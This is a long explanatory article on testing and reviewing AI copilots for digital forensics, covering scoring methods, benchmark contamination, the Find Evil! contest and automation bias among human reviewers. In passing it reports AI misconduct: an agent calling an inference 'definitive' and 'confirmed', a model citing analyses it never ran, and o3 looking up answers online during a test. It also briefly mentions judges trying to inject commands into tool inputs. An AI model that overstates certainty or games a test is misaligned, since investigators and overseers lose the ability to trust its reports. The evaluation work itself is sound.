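The chain of calls behind a finding is usually much shorter than the run, because many calls in a long run don't depend on each other. The finding about the client spreadsheets in the Marsh case needed six calls. If each call had a 98 per cent chance of being correct, 89 per cent of such chains would have no error. When two sets of records could support the same finding, the investigator should prefer the set that needs fewer calls.

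### When an agent checks its own work

Several copilots try to disprove their findings before a person sees them, as Mulder does in its alternative-narrative phase. Barnhart, a judge in the contest, wants AI kept out of validation, but she praised Mulder for requiring sources and challenging them.

Protocol SIFT++, which came fifth, has a second agent, Skeptic, that reruns the tools and tries to refute the first agent's findings. According to SANS, it withdrew a rootkit finding that the harness had confirmed. A rootkit is malware that hides inside the operating system. Rathan Ramachandra, one of the judges, described the false alarm as a "symbol artifact". Memory analysis tools use symbols to locate the operating system's data, and if the symbols are wrong or incomplete, ordinary memory can look as if someone has tampered with it.

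This shows that a second pass can catch a serious error of interpretation, and that the label "confirmed" was wrong on the earlier run. SANS reports that another finalist withdrew four false alarms, and it advises buyers to ask whether an agent has ever retracted a finding and to request the log. The log is worth requesting, but the number of retractions means little by itself, because an agent with a poor first pass can also retract many findings. SANS doesn't report how often the agents retracted findings that were true.

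A checker also needs access to the evidence behind the claims. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims that a research agent had made, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an auditing agent to find the false ones. Given the complete, well-organised record of the research, the auditor achieved an F1 score of 0.965. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that are false with the share of false claims that the auditor flags, and a perfect score is 1. Given only the report, the auditor scored 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so a second agent that reads only the finished report is a very weak check.

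The organisation of the record mattered too. Queen and colleagues repeated the test with records from two other research systems. In one report, they deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to test it. All three auditors missed the deletion, although the evidence was in the record, scattered over several experiments. A forensic harness can avoid some of this scattering by storing each finding together with its tool calls, outputs and row identifiers.

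Two agents that run on the same model are likely to share some misunderstandings. In Mulder, the same planner, executor and analyst handle both the main analysis and the challenge to it. By default, the model that interpreted the evidence also judges the objections.

Choosing a model from another company helps less than one might expect. In 11 cases without the table, OpenAI's Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet both gave the same correct answer, but nothing in the log supported it. Their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Barnhart likewise refuses to count agreement among language models as validation.

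A second check adds more when it works differently from the first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that their annotators had seen. The model recognised about 95 per cent of the traceable numbers, far more than the strict program did, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. When the model and the program both accepted a number, the annotators agreed in 51 of 52 cases. A laboratory could let code certify what it can, then use a model to sort the rest for a person to review.

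The next table applies this to the 14:02 finding.

| Second check | What it has in common with the first agent | Would it catch the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The same model reads call 212 again | Model, tool and evidence | Only if it happens to question the time zone or the cause |
| A model from another company reads call 212 | Tool and evidence | Perhaps, but it may make the same assumption |
| A second program parses the master file table | Evidence | No, it shows the same correct time |
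| Code converts every time to local time | Evidence | It catches the four hours but not the syncing program |
| The examiner decodes the syncing program's log | Only the laptop | Yes, if the log covers 12 March |
| The examiner runs the syncing program on a test laptop | Nothing | It shows whether the program can produce such dates, not whether it did so here |

Two programs that agree to the second would be reassuring but of little use here. Barnhart saw the same problem with three vendors' tools. To test an interpretation, the investigator needs a record from a different source.

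### Evidence that nobody examined

All four questions start from a finding, so they can't reveal a document the copilot never opened or a log that was missing from the start. Luke Pearson, a contest judge, ran Mulder on a test disk image and told SANS that it identified 119 of 143 artefacts of compromise. Even a perfect check of those 119 would not have revealed the other 24.

A coverage audit, such as the one in Mulder's fourth phase, looks for these gaps. In the Marsh case, it would show that the agent had never parsed the jump lists, or had indexed the event logs but not used them. The investigator can then ask for the missing work or record why it is unnecessary.

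This kind of audit has two weaknesses. It counts a source as covered even if the agent ran a tool and cited one line of its output without considering the rest. It also compares the evidence only with itself, so it can miss a source that should exist but doesn't.

A published Mulder report shows the second problem. The copilot noticed the gap but underrated its importance. In *Digital Forensic Investigation Report* (2026), Mulder made 292 tool calls in about an hour to investigate a Windows computer whose remote-access service was open to the internet. Four outside addresses had tried passwords on 16 November 2020, and the main question was whether any of them got in.

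Windows records successful and failed logons in its Security log, but the log for 16 November was missing and the archived logs ended on 6 November. Mulder disclosed this gap in a separate section, but still called its conclusion that nobody got in "definitive". It based that conclusion mainly on two user accounts whose last recorded logins were before the attack, and on a memory image that showed no suspicious processes or connections.

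That evidence is useful, but weaker than "definitive" suggests. The report dates the memory image to about 02:36 and the last recorded password attempt to 02:50:31, so the image cannot show anything that happened in the final 14 minutes. The argument from the last logins holds only if every successful remote logon updates that record, which an examiner would have to confirm for this version of Windows and this account type. The report also labels all seven of its findings "confirmed" and none "inference", although a conclusion from missing traces is always an inference. It would be more careful to say that the available records contain no sign of a successful logon and that the log most likely to show one is missing.

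Code could have flagged this gap more forcefully. For each version of Windows, a laboratory can list the sources that a computer should contain. The harness can then check whether each source is present, whether a tool could read it, whether its entries cover the period in question, and whether the agent used it. In this case, the last Security log entry was ten days too early. The harness could require a person to read the list of gaps before it releases any finding that something did not happen.

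The list also has to include evidence outside the folder that the copilot received. An audit of Marsh's laptop won't show her USB stick as unread, because the stick was never in that folder. The investigator has to add it by hand, using the registry entry that shows it existed.

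## Measuring how accurate a copilot is

Checking a finding against the evidence shows whether one claim in one case is correct. To measure how often a copilot is right, a laboratory runs it on a test case whose facts are known and scores its report against an answer key listing those facts. The laboratory should do this before the copilot's first real case and again after any change of model, prompt or tool, since each can change the findings.

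### One report, scored six ways

A laboratory can turn the Marsh story into a test case. An examiner plays Marsh's part on a spare laptop, copies files to a USB stick and writes down what she does and when. Her notes become an answer key of 10 facts. Suppose a copilot then investigates the laptop and makes 12 claims.

| Outcome | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact stated exactly | 5 | The stick's serial number |
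| Related evidence found, but not the exact fact | 3 | "Someone opened client files from the stick", when the key names three spreadsheets |
| Fact missed | 2 | The Pricing folder |
| Claim that conflicts with the key | 2 | "The user deleted the originals", when she left them in place |
| Claim that the key doesn't cover | 2 | "Someone installed a PDF reader in January" |

Five measures follow from these counts.

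| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match: facts that the copilot stated exactly | 5 of 10 facts | 50% |
| Detection: facts for which it found at least related evidence | 8 of 10 facts | 80% |
| Recall: facts that it found | 5 or 8 of 10 facts | 50% or 80% |
| Precision: claims that are true | 8 of 10 or 8 of 12 claims | 80% or 67% |
| Contradicted claims: claims that conflict with the key | 2 of 12 claims | 17% |

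Recall depends on whether a near miss counts as found, so two vendors could score this same report and honestly advertise 50 and 80 per cent recall. Precision depends on how the scorer treats the two claims outside the key, which may well be true. She can leave them out, count them as false, or check them by hand, which is slowest but best.

Neither precision nor recall means much alone. A copilot would have perfect precision if it made one true claim and stopped, and perfect recall for stolen files if it called every file on the laptop stolen.

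The sixth measure is the variation between runs. If the first run states five facts exactly and two more runs state four and six, the median is five and the range is four to six. A laboratory that made only one run before an update and one after it could mistake a difference between four and six for the effect of the update.

### Mulder on a public test case

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes practice cases for forensic examiners. In one, the *CFReDS Data Leakage Case*, a fictional employee leaks confidential data. Mulder's developers ran three models on this case three times each, with the same evidence, prompts and tools, and scored each report on 20 facts from the answer key.

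They published the median and range of three runs for each measure, which is enough to work out all three values. The table lists these values in ascending order as numbers of facts, with the median percentage in brackets.

| Model | Stated exactly | At least related evidence | Contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9, 9, 10 (45%) | 18, 19, 19 (95%) | 1, 2, 2 (10%) |
| Kimi K3 | 7, 7, 10 (35%) | 16, 18, 19 (90%) | 4, 4, 5 (20%) |
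| GLM-5 | 4, 4, 5 (20%) | 15, 15, 18 (75%) | 2, 4, 5 (20%) |

The last column rests on an assumption, because *mulder* doesn't state what its false positives are a percentage of. Every published value is a multiple of 5, which fits a denominator of 20, so 10 per cent probably means two contradictions. Readers can check this in the scorecards that the project publishes for every run before relying on the figure. The measure counts only claims that conflict with the key, so the total number of false claims may be higher.

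In a typical run with Opus, Mulder found evidence related to 19 facts and stated 9 of them exactly. For the other ten or so, it reached the right part of the evidence but didn't give the serial number, label, filename, timestamp or count in the answer key. Findings like these are good enough for leads. If a copilot reports that someone connected a SanDisk stick to Marsh's laptop on 11 March, her employer knows to ask for the stick back. But to show that a stick from Marsh's desk is the same one, the investigator needs the serial number and may have to look it up herself.

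The percentages also don't separate details that Mulder left out from details that it got wrong. If Mulder omits a detail, the investigator has to look it up, but a serial number with one wrong digit could lead her to rule out the right stick. In a real case, she has no answer key showing which nine facts are exact, so she has to open the record behind every name, number and time that goes into her report.

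Twenty facts are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. If they were a random sample of the facts in such cases, an exact-match score of 9 out of 20 would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 26 to 66 per cent for the true rate. The interval would be 76 to 99 per cent for detection and 3 to 30 per cent for contradicted claims. Repeating the run doesn't narrow these intervals much, because each run uses the same 20 questions about the same case.

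Comparisons between the models are similarly rough. Opus and Kimi K3 both reached 10 exact facts in their best runs, so their difference on this measure could be due to chance. They differ more clearly in contradicted claims, with two in the worst Opus run and four in the best Kimi run.

Mulder's developers scored the runs themselves. NIST's questions and answers fill almost 40 pages, and *mulder* doesn't explain how the developers reduced them to 20 items. They also decided what counts as related evidence, and a generous interpretation would raise the detection score. But they published every report and log unmodified, so an outsider can score the runs again. They also name nine models they tried and don't recommend. Three of these ran three times and stated at most one fact exactly. The other six ran once or twice and either produced no usable report, failed in the first phase, or detected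 at most 40 per cent of the facts.

Those failures are strong evidence for testing again when the model changes. With the same harness, the number of exact facts ranged from one or none to ten, depending on the model. The published scores therefore apply only to Opus 4.6 in version 1.5.2 of Mulder. The project now distributes version 1.5.11 and Anthropic has released newer models, so a laboratory that uses the newer version or a newer model has to run its own test.

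### What the Find Evil! judges tested

Outsiders also tested Mulder in Find Evil!, which ran from 15 April to 15 June 2026. SANS reports that 4,413 people registered and that 123 of the 291 entries met the entry requirements. Ninety practising incident responders then did 1,775 evaluations, about 14 per qualifying entry.

The judging had three rounds. In the first, judges ran the entries on real case data and gave more than 10,000 scores on individual criteria. In the second, they attacked the safeguards, for example by trying to slip extra commands into a tool's inputs. In the third, they ran finalists on evidence the teams had never seen, traced findings back to the raw artefacts, and disregarded any claim they couldn't reproduce. The third round is the most useful for predicting casework, because the teams couldn't tune their agents to the evidence in advance.

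The contest produced a ranking, but the announcements don't give recall or precision for all 123 entries on a common case. They report separate figures for three of the winners.

| Entry | Reported result | What a buyer would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mulder (first) | 119 of 143 artefacts of compromise, or 83%, on one judge's test disk | How many false claims it made |
| FindEvil (fourth) | 98.6% recall on 552 test attacks | How often it raised an alarm without an attack |
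| Protocol SIFT++ (fifth) | Perfect precision and recall on M57, a well-known training case | Whether the model already knew the case |

These percentages can't be used to rank the three agents, because each comes from a different test. Mulder's 83 per cent doesn't contradict its detection score of 95 per cent, because Luke Pearson, the judge who ran Mulder, counted artefacts on a different disk.

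SANS also reports that a judge took less than a minute to reproduce one finalist's claim to have made no contradictory statements. Mulder needs about an hour for the NIST case, so the judge probably replayed saved results or ran a very small test. A buyer who hears that someone reproduced a result should ask whether they investigated the evidence again or only recalculated the score.

### Real citations and wrong conclusions

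Mulder rejects every invented citation, but it still made one or two contradicted claims per run with Opus and up to five with the other models. SANS calls the end of fabrication a "solved-problem milestone" on its results page, which is true only of invented citations. A laboratory should expect wrong conclusions even from a harness that has eliminated invented citations.

*witness*, a later tool by the contest entrant vinayvobbili, gives an example. To capture a computer's memory, an examiner runs a program that loads its own driver into the operating system. An agent may find this driver in the captured memory and report it as a rootkit. The citation check passes because the driver is in the captured memory, even though the examiner's own program put it there.

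vinayvobbili argues that forensic agents usually fail by inventing threats, and seldom by missing them. The published results don't support this as a general rule. With Opus, Mulder missed one or two of NIST's 20 facts altogether and made one or two contradicted claims. On Pearson's disk, it missed 24 artefacts.

### Tests of single skills

Some tests measure the parts of an investigation separately. *AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, 2025) turns NIST's test material for conventional forensic tools into an automatic scoring system. It has 63 test cases with 10,968 variations, covering five skills: searching for text, recovering deleted files, rebuilding files from fragments, reading the Windows registry and reading SQLite databases. It accepts results from ordinary programs, code written by a model, and agents.

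Each skill has its own definition of a correct answer. A text search is correct if it returns the right lines. A recovered file has to contain all of its original disk blocks. A rebuilt image counts as correct if it opens and shares at least 20 per cent of its bytes with the original. That threshold is lenient if the case depends on a detail in the picture.

Almost all the F1 scores in the paper are 1, the maximum for this combined measure of precision and recall. Wickramasekara and colleagues mostly fed in the known correct answers to check the scoring, so the scores don't measure any AI agent's accuracy.

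The registry test also shows that an answer key can depend on the software that produced it. NIST supplied the registry files without a list of their contents, so Wickramasekara and colleagues extracted them with a program called regipy and used its output as the key. A second program, python-registry, matched about 95 per cent of the key in several cases but scored 0.0036 on one deliberately manipulated file. The score can't show which program read the file correctly, so if a copilot does badly on a test like this, an examiner should look at the file before concluding that the copilot made a mistake.

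DFIR-Metric, an earlier test that Wickramasekara and colleagues describe, has three parts: multiple-choice questions, puzzles with a hidden answer, and text searches on disk images. The multiple-choice questions test knowledge of forensics, but not whether a model will open the jump lists when nobody has mentioned them.

Tests of single skills are most useful for finding the cause of a failure. If a copilot misses a deleted spreadsheet, the laboratory can test the recovery program alone. If the program works, the model probably chose the wrong tool or misread the output.

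### Tests of longer investigations

Several recent tests cover longer tasks, mostly responses to security alerts. Blackard observes at the start of the GIAC study of triage agents that many AI tools can summarise an alert, but investigations usually need more than that. *SIR-Bench* measures this difference by scoring whether the agent found new evidence as well as whether its verdict was correct, using 794 test cases based on 129 real incident patterns. An agent that only rephrases the alert can get the verdict right and still score badly on new evidence. In the Marsh case, a scorer using this approach would give no credit for facts already in the brief.

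*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compares 11 models on SIABench, a benchmark with 25 detailed investigations and 135 alerts to sort. The investigations include analyzing memory, network traffic, malware and phishing emails. Some alerts are false alarms, which matters because a test with only real attacks rewards an agent that always reports an attack.

OpenSec shows how large this problem can be. Its agents respond to a simulated incident in which the attacker has planted misleading evidence, and they can act to contain the threat. All six models identified the real threat when they acted, but their false positive rates ranged from 45 to 97.5 per cent. Reporting only detection would have made them look excellent. The forensic equivalent would be a copilot that names the right suspect along with several innocent colleagues.

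*CTI-REALM Transparency Document* describes a test in which an agent reads a threat report, finds the relevant data and writes a rule to detect the attack. The final rule counts for 65 per cent of the score and the steps before it for 35 per cent, so an agent could get 35 per cent with a useless rule. Step scores help a developer find weaknesses, but a laboratory should keep them separate from the score for the conclusion, because good steps don't make up for a wrong accusation.

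These tests are closer to a copilot's work than AutoDFBench, but they involve responding to alerts rather than examining seized laptops. An incident responder can isolate a computer as a precaution and reconnect it an hour later if the alarm was false. A forensic examiner who wrongly reports that Marsh copied files can't undo the damage so easily.

### Agents that examine images

Image forensics has more test data, because researchers can forge thousands of pictures and record exactly what they changed. *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called ATAR with 22 forensic tools. It can enlarge part of a picture or run a tool that looks for traces of editing, such as uneven compression or sensor noise that doesn't match the rest of the image. It uses the result to choose its next step.

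On six sets of images that it hadn't trained on, ATAR had an average F1 of 78.5 per cent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if half the images in a set are forged, a program that calls every image forged has an F1 of 67 per cent, from a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 50 per cent. Tan and colleagues treat scores of 66 to 69 per cent as near chance.

The share of images each system judged correctly is easier to interpret. ATAR got 74.6 per cent right, so it was wrong about one in four. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, which had neither ATAR's tools nor its special training, got 65.2 and 62.7 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both. TruFor, a specialised detector from 2023, got 63.3 per cent.

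Tan and colleagues also tested whether the tools helped. ATAR's F1 was 75.1 per cent without tools and 72.6 per cent when it received the output of a randomly chosen tool. An unsuitable tool lowered the score because the model treated irrelevant highlights as evidence of forgery. Adding tools to a copilot can therefore reduce its accuracy, so a laboratory should test it again even after an update that only adds tools.

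Their most important result for investigators is that a correct verdict can come with false reasons. They had a language model review explanations for 200 images, and three people checked a sample of 50. When the systems correctly identified a forgery, 7.2 per cent of ATAR's explanations contained at least one invented claim, compared with 34.8 per cent of Gemini's. Gemini sometimes cited a forensic analysis that it had no tool to run.

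When Tan and colleagues trained a version of ATAR without rewarding good reasoning, the share of correct verdicts with invented evidence tripled to 21.6 per cent, but F1 fell by only 0.6 percentage points. A test that scored only the verdict would have shown almost no difference between the two versions. A laboratory needs to score the reasons for a finding as well as the finding, because an investigator has to explain both.

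Results also depend on how closely the test resembles the training data. ATAR reached 99.9 per cent F1 on deepfakes from a collection it had trained on, far above its score on the six unfamiliar sets. *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar agent, which has 12 forensic tools, on 2,100 images. The fake test images come from the same generators as the training images, so the test doesn't measure how well the agent would detect fakes from a new generator.

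### Answer keys that the model may have seen

A model may have learned the answers to a public test case during training. The copy of the answer key in NIST's archive dates from July 2018, years before any model in Mulder's table was trained. The suspect's name, which reads as "I am an informant", would make the case easy to recognise from a single folder name.

Software engineering has already had this problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why the company stopped using a popular test in which models fix bugs in real programs. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the human-written fixes that served as the answer key.

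Opus can't simply have reproduced NIST's key, or it would have stated more than 9 or 10 of the 20 facts exactly. Partial memorization could still have helped it find evidence, for example if it had memorized which devices and programs the suspect used but not the serial numbers. This would raise detection more than exact match, as in Mulder's results. An agent that investigates well but reports carelessly would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

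Keeping the answer key private helps, but solutions still get out. Digital Corpora's *Solutions* offers encrypted answers to the M57 cases, and only teachers and some government staff can get the password. Yet Bajpai (2015) published a walkthrough of one M57 case in January, in *Forensics investigation of document exfiltration involving spear phishing*, and changed it in March because teachers were still using the case. Protocol SIFT++'s perfect score on M57 is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a new case.

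A laboratory can look for memorised answers in two ways. It can give the model the name of the case and the questions, but no evidence, and count the correct answers. It can also change details in a copy of the case, such as a serial number or a date. If the copilot reports the original value, it took that value from memory. A model that answers no questions correctly without the evidence may still recognise the case once it has the files, so using a new, unpublished case is safer than relying on either test.

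An agent with network access can also look up the answers during the test. NIST found that OpenAI's o3 model did this in 2 of 498 software tasks, by fetching a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair. Mulder's agent has no network tools, but an agent with a command line might do the same.

Developers can also overfit an agent to a familiar case without a leak. *Dataset Documentation*, from another forensic-agent project, states that the project optimises for a well-known SANS dataset so that its accuracy figures match a recognised baseline. This makes results easier to compare, but each time a developer fixes an error on one case and retests on that case, the score becomes a poorer guide to accuracy on new cases.

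### How well would a person do?

Mulder's results don't include a human examiner scored the same way on the same case, so it's hard to judge whether 45 per cent exact match is poor. An experienced examiner might state 18 of the 20 facts exactly, or she might also give a general description where the key has an exact count.

*Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Examiners* (Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a human baseline. A black-box study compares people's answers with the known truth without examining how they reached those answers. Anyone who worked in digital forensics could take part, and participants examined a mock phone case and a mock hard drive case. NIST wanted to know how results varied with education, experience and workplace.

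Those results can't serve directly as a baseline for Mulder, because the questions were different and the participants chose to take part. But the method would transfer easily. A laboratory could give the same new case to several examiners and a copilot, hide the source of each report, and have one person score them all. It should also time the examiners and count the hours someone spends checking the copilot's report.

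### A minimum test protocol

The following protocol is a judgement based on the evidence above, and no standards body has approved it. It is meant for a laboratory that has a few days to test a copilot before using it on real cases.

1. **Fix the set-up.** Record the versions of the model, harness and tools, along with the prompts and settings. The results apply only to this combination.

2. **Prepare four cases that nobody has published.** One should resemble the laboratory's usual work. In the second, nothing improper happened. The third lacks an important log, and the fourth comes with a brief that names the wrong suspect. The last three show whether the copilot accuses someone without good reason.

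3. **Write the answer key before the first run.** List about 20 facts per case and state what counts as an exact match and as related evidence. Include some questions that the evidence can't answer, for which "unresolved" is the correct answer. Keep the key on a computer that the copilot can't reach.

4. **Run each case at least three times without network access.** At Mulder's speed with Opus, 12 runs take about 15 hours, mostly unattended. Keep every report, including those from failed runs.

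5. **Have someone other than the developer do the scoring.** A second person should score part of the work separately, so that the laboratory can see whether they apply the rules in the same way. They should check claims outside the key by hand, and check whether the cited evidence supports each correct finding.

6. **Report counts as well as percentages.** Give exact matches, detections, missed facts, contradicted claims and other false claims for every run. If *n* independent claims contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Twenty correct claims allow a rate of up to about 15 per cent, and it takes about 60 to bring that below 5 per cent. Claims from the same case often share a cause of error, so the real uncertainty is larger. A US court may also ask for a known error rate.

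7. **Give at least one case to an examiner who hasn't seen the key.** Score her report by the same rules and record her time.

8. **Set the pass marks before anyone sees the results.** They should depend on the use. A copilot that ranks folders for a first look needs high detection and can tolerate some false leads. One that drafts findings should have very few contradicted claims, and a single false accusation in the second or fourth case should be enough to fail it.

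9. **Test again after every change.** A new model or a new prompt requires all four cases. After a change to one tool, the laboratory can test that tool alone and then run one affected case three times. It should compare the new range with the old one, because Kimi K3's exact matches varied from 7 to 10 with no change at all. If an outside company hosts the model, a monthly run of one case can reveal changes that the company hasn't announced.

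## Reviewing results: what people catch and what they miss

Every framework for copilots leaves the final check to a person, which protects a case only if that person notices the copilot's mistakes. In a 2026 experiment, people who reviewed an agent's finished work accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers.

### Omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result with less checking than one's own work would get. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured it in an experiment. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, and half of them had an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the volunteers who flew without it did better.

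An imperfect aid can lead people into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that other instruments show because the aid gives no warning. For example, a copilot might never mention the Pricing folder on Marsh's USB stick, and the reviewer might not notice the omission. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite information that contradicts it. A reviewer could make this error by signing a copilot's finding that Marsh copied the price list at 14:02 without asking what else could have created the file.

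A remedy for one kind of error may not reduce the other. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught some participants about automation bias. Those participants then made fewer errors of commission, but just as many errors of omission. A laboratory that warns its examiners about AI can therefore expect them to doubt more of what the copilot writes, but not to notice more of what it leaves out.

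These experiments are old, and a student in a simulator has seconds to react, while an examiner has hours. But the student's instruments were all in view, while an examiner may have to find the contradicting record among several hundred thousand rows.

### Reviewing an agent's finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, the research agent that lets users edit its plans. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

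In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong, six of them because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

In the second study, participants judged the agent's finished answers. They saw one of three summaries and could also open the agent's full record.

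| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 7.1 min |
| Text with links to the supporting screenshots | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 4.9 min |
| Checklist of requirements, plus the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 9.0 min |

Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap between them. But links to the evidence were not enough, since participants who had them still missed almost half of the wrong answers. People who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others were reassured just by seeing that there was evidence. An investigator could make the same mistake when reading a copilot's tidy account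 of its six phases of work.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the original display with a new one that combined the checklist with highlighted evidence and links into the full record. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the original display and 77 per cent with the new one. Judging by the published figures, the whole difference came from correct answers, because participants wrongly rejected two of them with the original display and none with the new one. They recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display.

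The new display did help them recognise wrong answers faster, in an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 before. It also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Average confidence in these cases rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, although the size of this effect is very uncertain because there were only 11 cases per display.

A reviewer who spent just under four minutes on each finding would need almost four hours to check a report with 60 of them. If she did no better than these participants, she would still miss nearly half of the errors.

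Many people checked the arithmetic or compared the text with the screenshots, but missed errors in other parts of the task. For a forensic finding, code can do most of that comparison, so the investigator's time is better spent judging whether the value supports the claim and what else could explain it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests another remedy: prompts that push people to think before they accept an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Participants judged the work less accurately in the three tasks with planted errors than in the two without. This fits the results for Magentic-UI, where people were much better at accepting good work than at rejecting bad work.

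None of these experiments used forensic evidence or forensic examiners. Examiners know their artefacts better than office workers know aquarium prices, and they expect to be cross-examined, but they also face longer records and less obvious errors. The figures are a reason to test reviewers, but they don't estimate how often examiners fail.

### What examiners find without a copilot

In a study published in 2021 that did not involve AI, Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested digital forensic examiners. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that 53 examiners from eight countries analysed the same evidence file, from a work computer in a case of leaked confidential information. Sunde and Dror had picked 11 traces in the file, none of them complex, and counted how many each examiner observed.

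All the examiners received the same scenario, and every group except the control also received background information. One group learned that the suspect had confessed. Another learned of a wage conflict in which the suspect had sided with the workers, a weak hint of guilt. A third received information that pointed to innocence.

The innocence group found the fewest traces, and the group with the weak hint found significantly more. The confession group found about as many as the control group, so stronger suspicion did not always lead people to find more evidence.

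A copilot's narrative is also background information if the reviewer reads it first. Sunde and Dror didn't test this, but their result suggests that a reassuring narrative may be the more dangerous kind. Someone who has just read that there is "no sign of copying" is in a similar position to the innocence group, and may stop looking too early. Stopping early would be an error of omission, the kind of error that training didn't reduce.

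The study also shows that an unaided examiner is an imperfect baseline. Nobody found all 11 traces. Two-thirds of the examiners found between five and eight, and about a quarter found four or fewer. Examiners with identical information also disagreed. The most consistent group scored 0.51 on the measure Sunde and Dror used, where anything below 0.667 is inadequate. The Justice Gap quotes their conclusion that there is "a serious and urgent need for quality assurance in digital forensic examinations".

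Experience may not solve this. Forensic Resources' *Results from a Black Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* reports that when examiners worked on mock cases in the NIST study by Guttman and colleagues, the only attribute associated with better scores was completing a certification programme. A copilot that misses three facts in twenty may therefore do as well as its reviewer. It would be unfair to reject the copilot for that, but the reviewer can't be assumed to find the three facts it missed.

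### How much review laboratories do now

*Evaluating the scope of peer review in digital forensics* (Bauge, Ryser and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 113 practitioners and managers in Norway and the UK. It used a seven-level hierarchy of peer review, which the table applies to the claim that Marsh copied the price list at 14:02.

| Level | What the reviewer does | Effect on the 14:02 claim |
|---|---|---|
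| 1–3. Administrative check, proof check, sense review | Checks that the report is complete, correctly spelled and clear | None, because the sentence is clear |
| 4. Conceptual review | Checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence as the report describes it | She may ask how a creation time shows who made the copy |
| 5. Sampled verification | Tests selected findings with another tool or method | Catches it if it is in the sample and the method tests the cause |
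| 6. Full verification | Tests every finding | Catches it if the method tests the cause |
| 7. Re-examination | A new examiner analyses all the evidence | May catch it, and may also find the Pricing folder |

The first three levels are even less useful for reviewing a copilot's report than a colleague's. Muddled sentences in a person's report can be a sign of muddled analysis, but language models write clean, orderly prose whether their findings are right or wrong.

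Most reviews stop at the fourth level. Only about 10 per cent of the UK managers and 5 per cent of the Norwegian ones reported that most or all of their cases go through verification. These shares represent 12 and 10 people, so they are rough. The main obstacle is lack of time. Among the Norwegian respondents, 59 per cent disagreed that they had enough time for quality control. A copilot that produces more reports adds to this workload. Bauge and colleagues plausibly assume that the upper levels catch more errors, but they didn't measure this.

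### Seeing the evidence before the conclusion

*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) builds on research showing that people can reach different decisions when they get the same information in a different order. For a copilot, the remedy is to show the reviewer the raw record first. In the Marsh case, the reviewer would read the row from the master file table and write down what it establishes before opening the copilot's claim about 14:02 and comparing the two.

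*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some support for hiding the AI's answer from people. The experiment used 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. When people saw the AI's top two answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right. On the questions it got wrong, their accuracy changed by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. When other participants answered parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, this pattern of overreliance disappeared.

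But on the questions that the AI got right, people who worked on the parts scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw its answers. A reviewer should therefore still see the copilot's conclusion, but only after she has written down her own reading. The experiment didn't test that sequence.

This design works mainly against errors of commission. The copilot still selects which rows the reviewer sees, so even if she reads each one with an open mind, she may never learn about a folder it ignored.

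### Checking a sample

A laboratory without time for full verification can check a random sample of findings. Suppose a copilot's report has 60 findings, 6 of them are wrong, and the reviewer checks 10. The chance that the first wrong finding falls outside her sample is 50 in 60. If it does, 49 of the remaining 59 places are outside the sample, so the chance for the second is 49 in 59, and so on. The chance that she sees none of the six is

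(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 0.32.

When a tenth of the report is wrong, the sample still contains no errors about one time in three. This figure also assumes she recognises every error she sees. The last column assumes she recognises half, which is close to the rate in the Magentic-UI studies.

| Findings checked | Chance of finding no error if she recognises all | Chance if she recognises half |
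|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 59% |
| 20 | 8% | 33% |
| 30 | 1% | 17% |
| 60 | 0% | 2% |

If six of the 60 findings are wrong, the investigator would have to check 23 to bring the chance of missing all six below 5 per cent. A sample of 10 contains one wrong finding on average, which leaves five in the rest, so a single error should lead to a check of all 60. It makes sense to sample only routine findings, and to verify every finding that accuses someone or rules something out.

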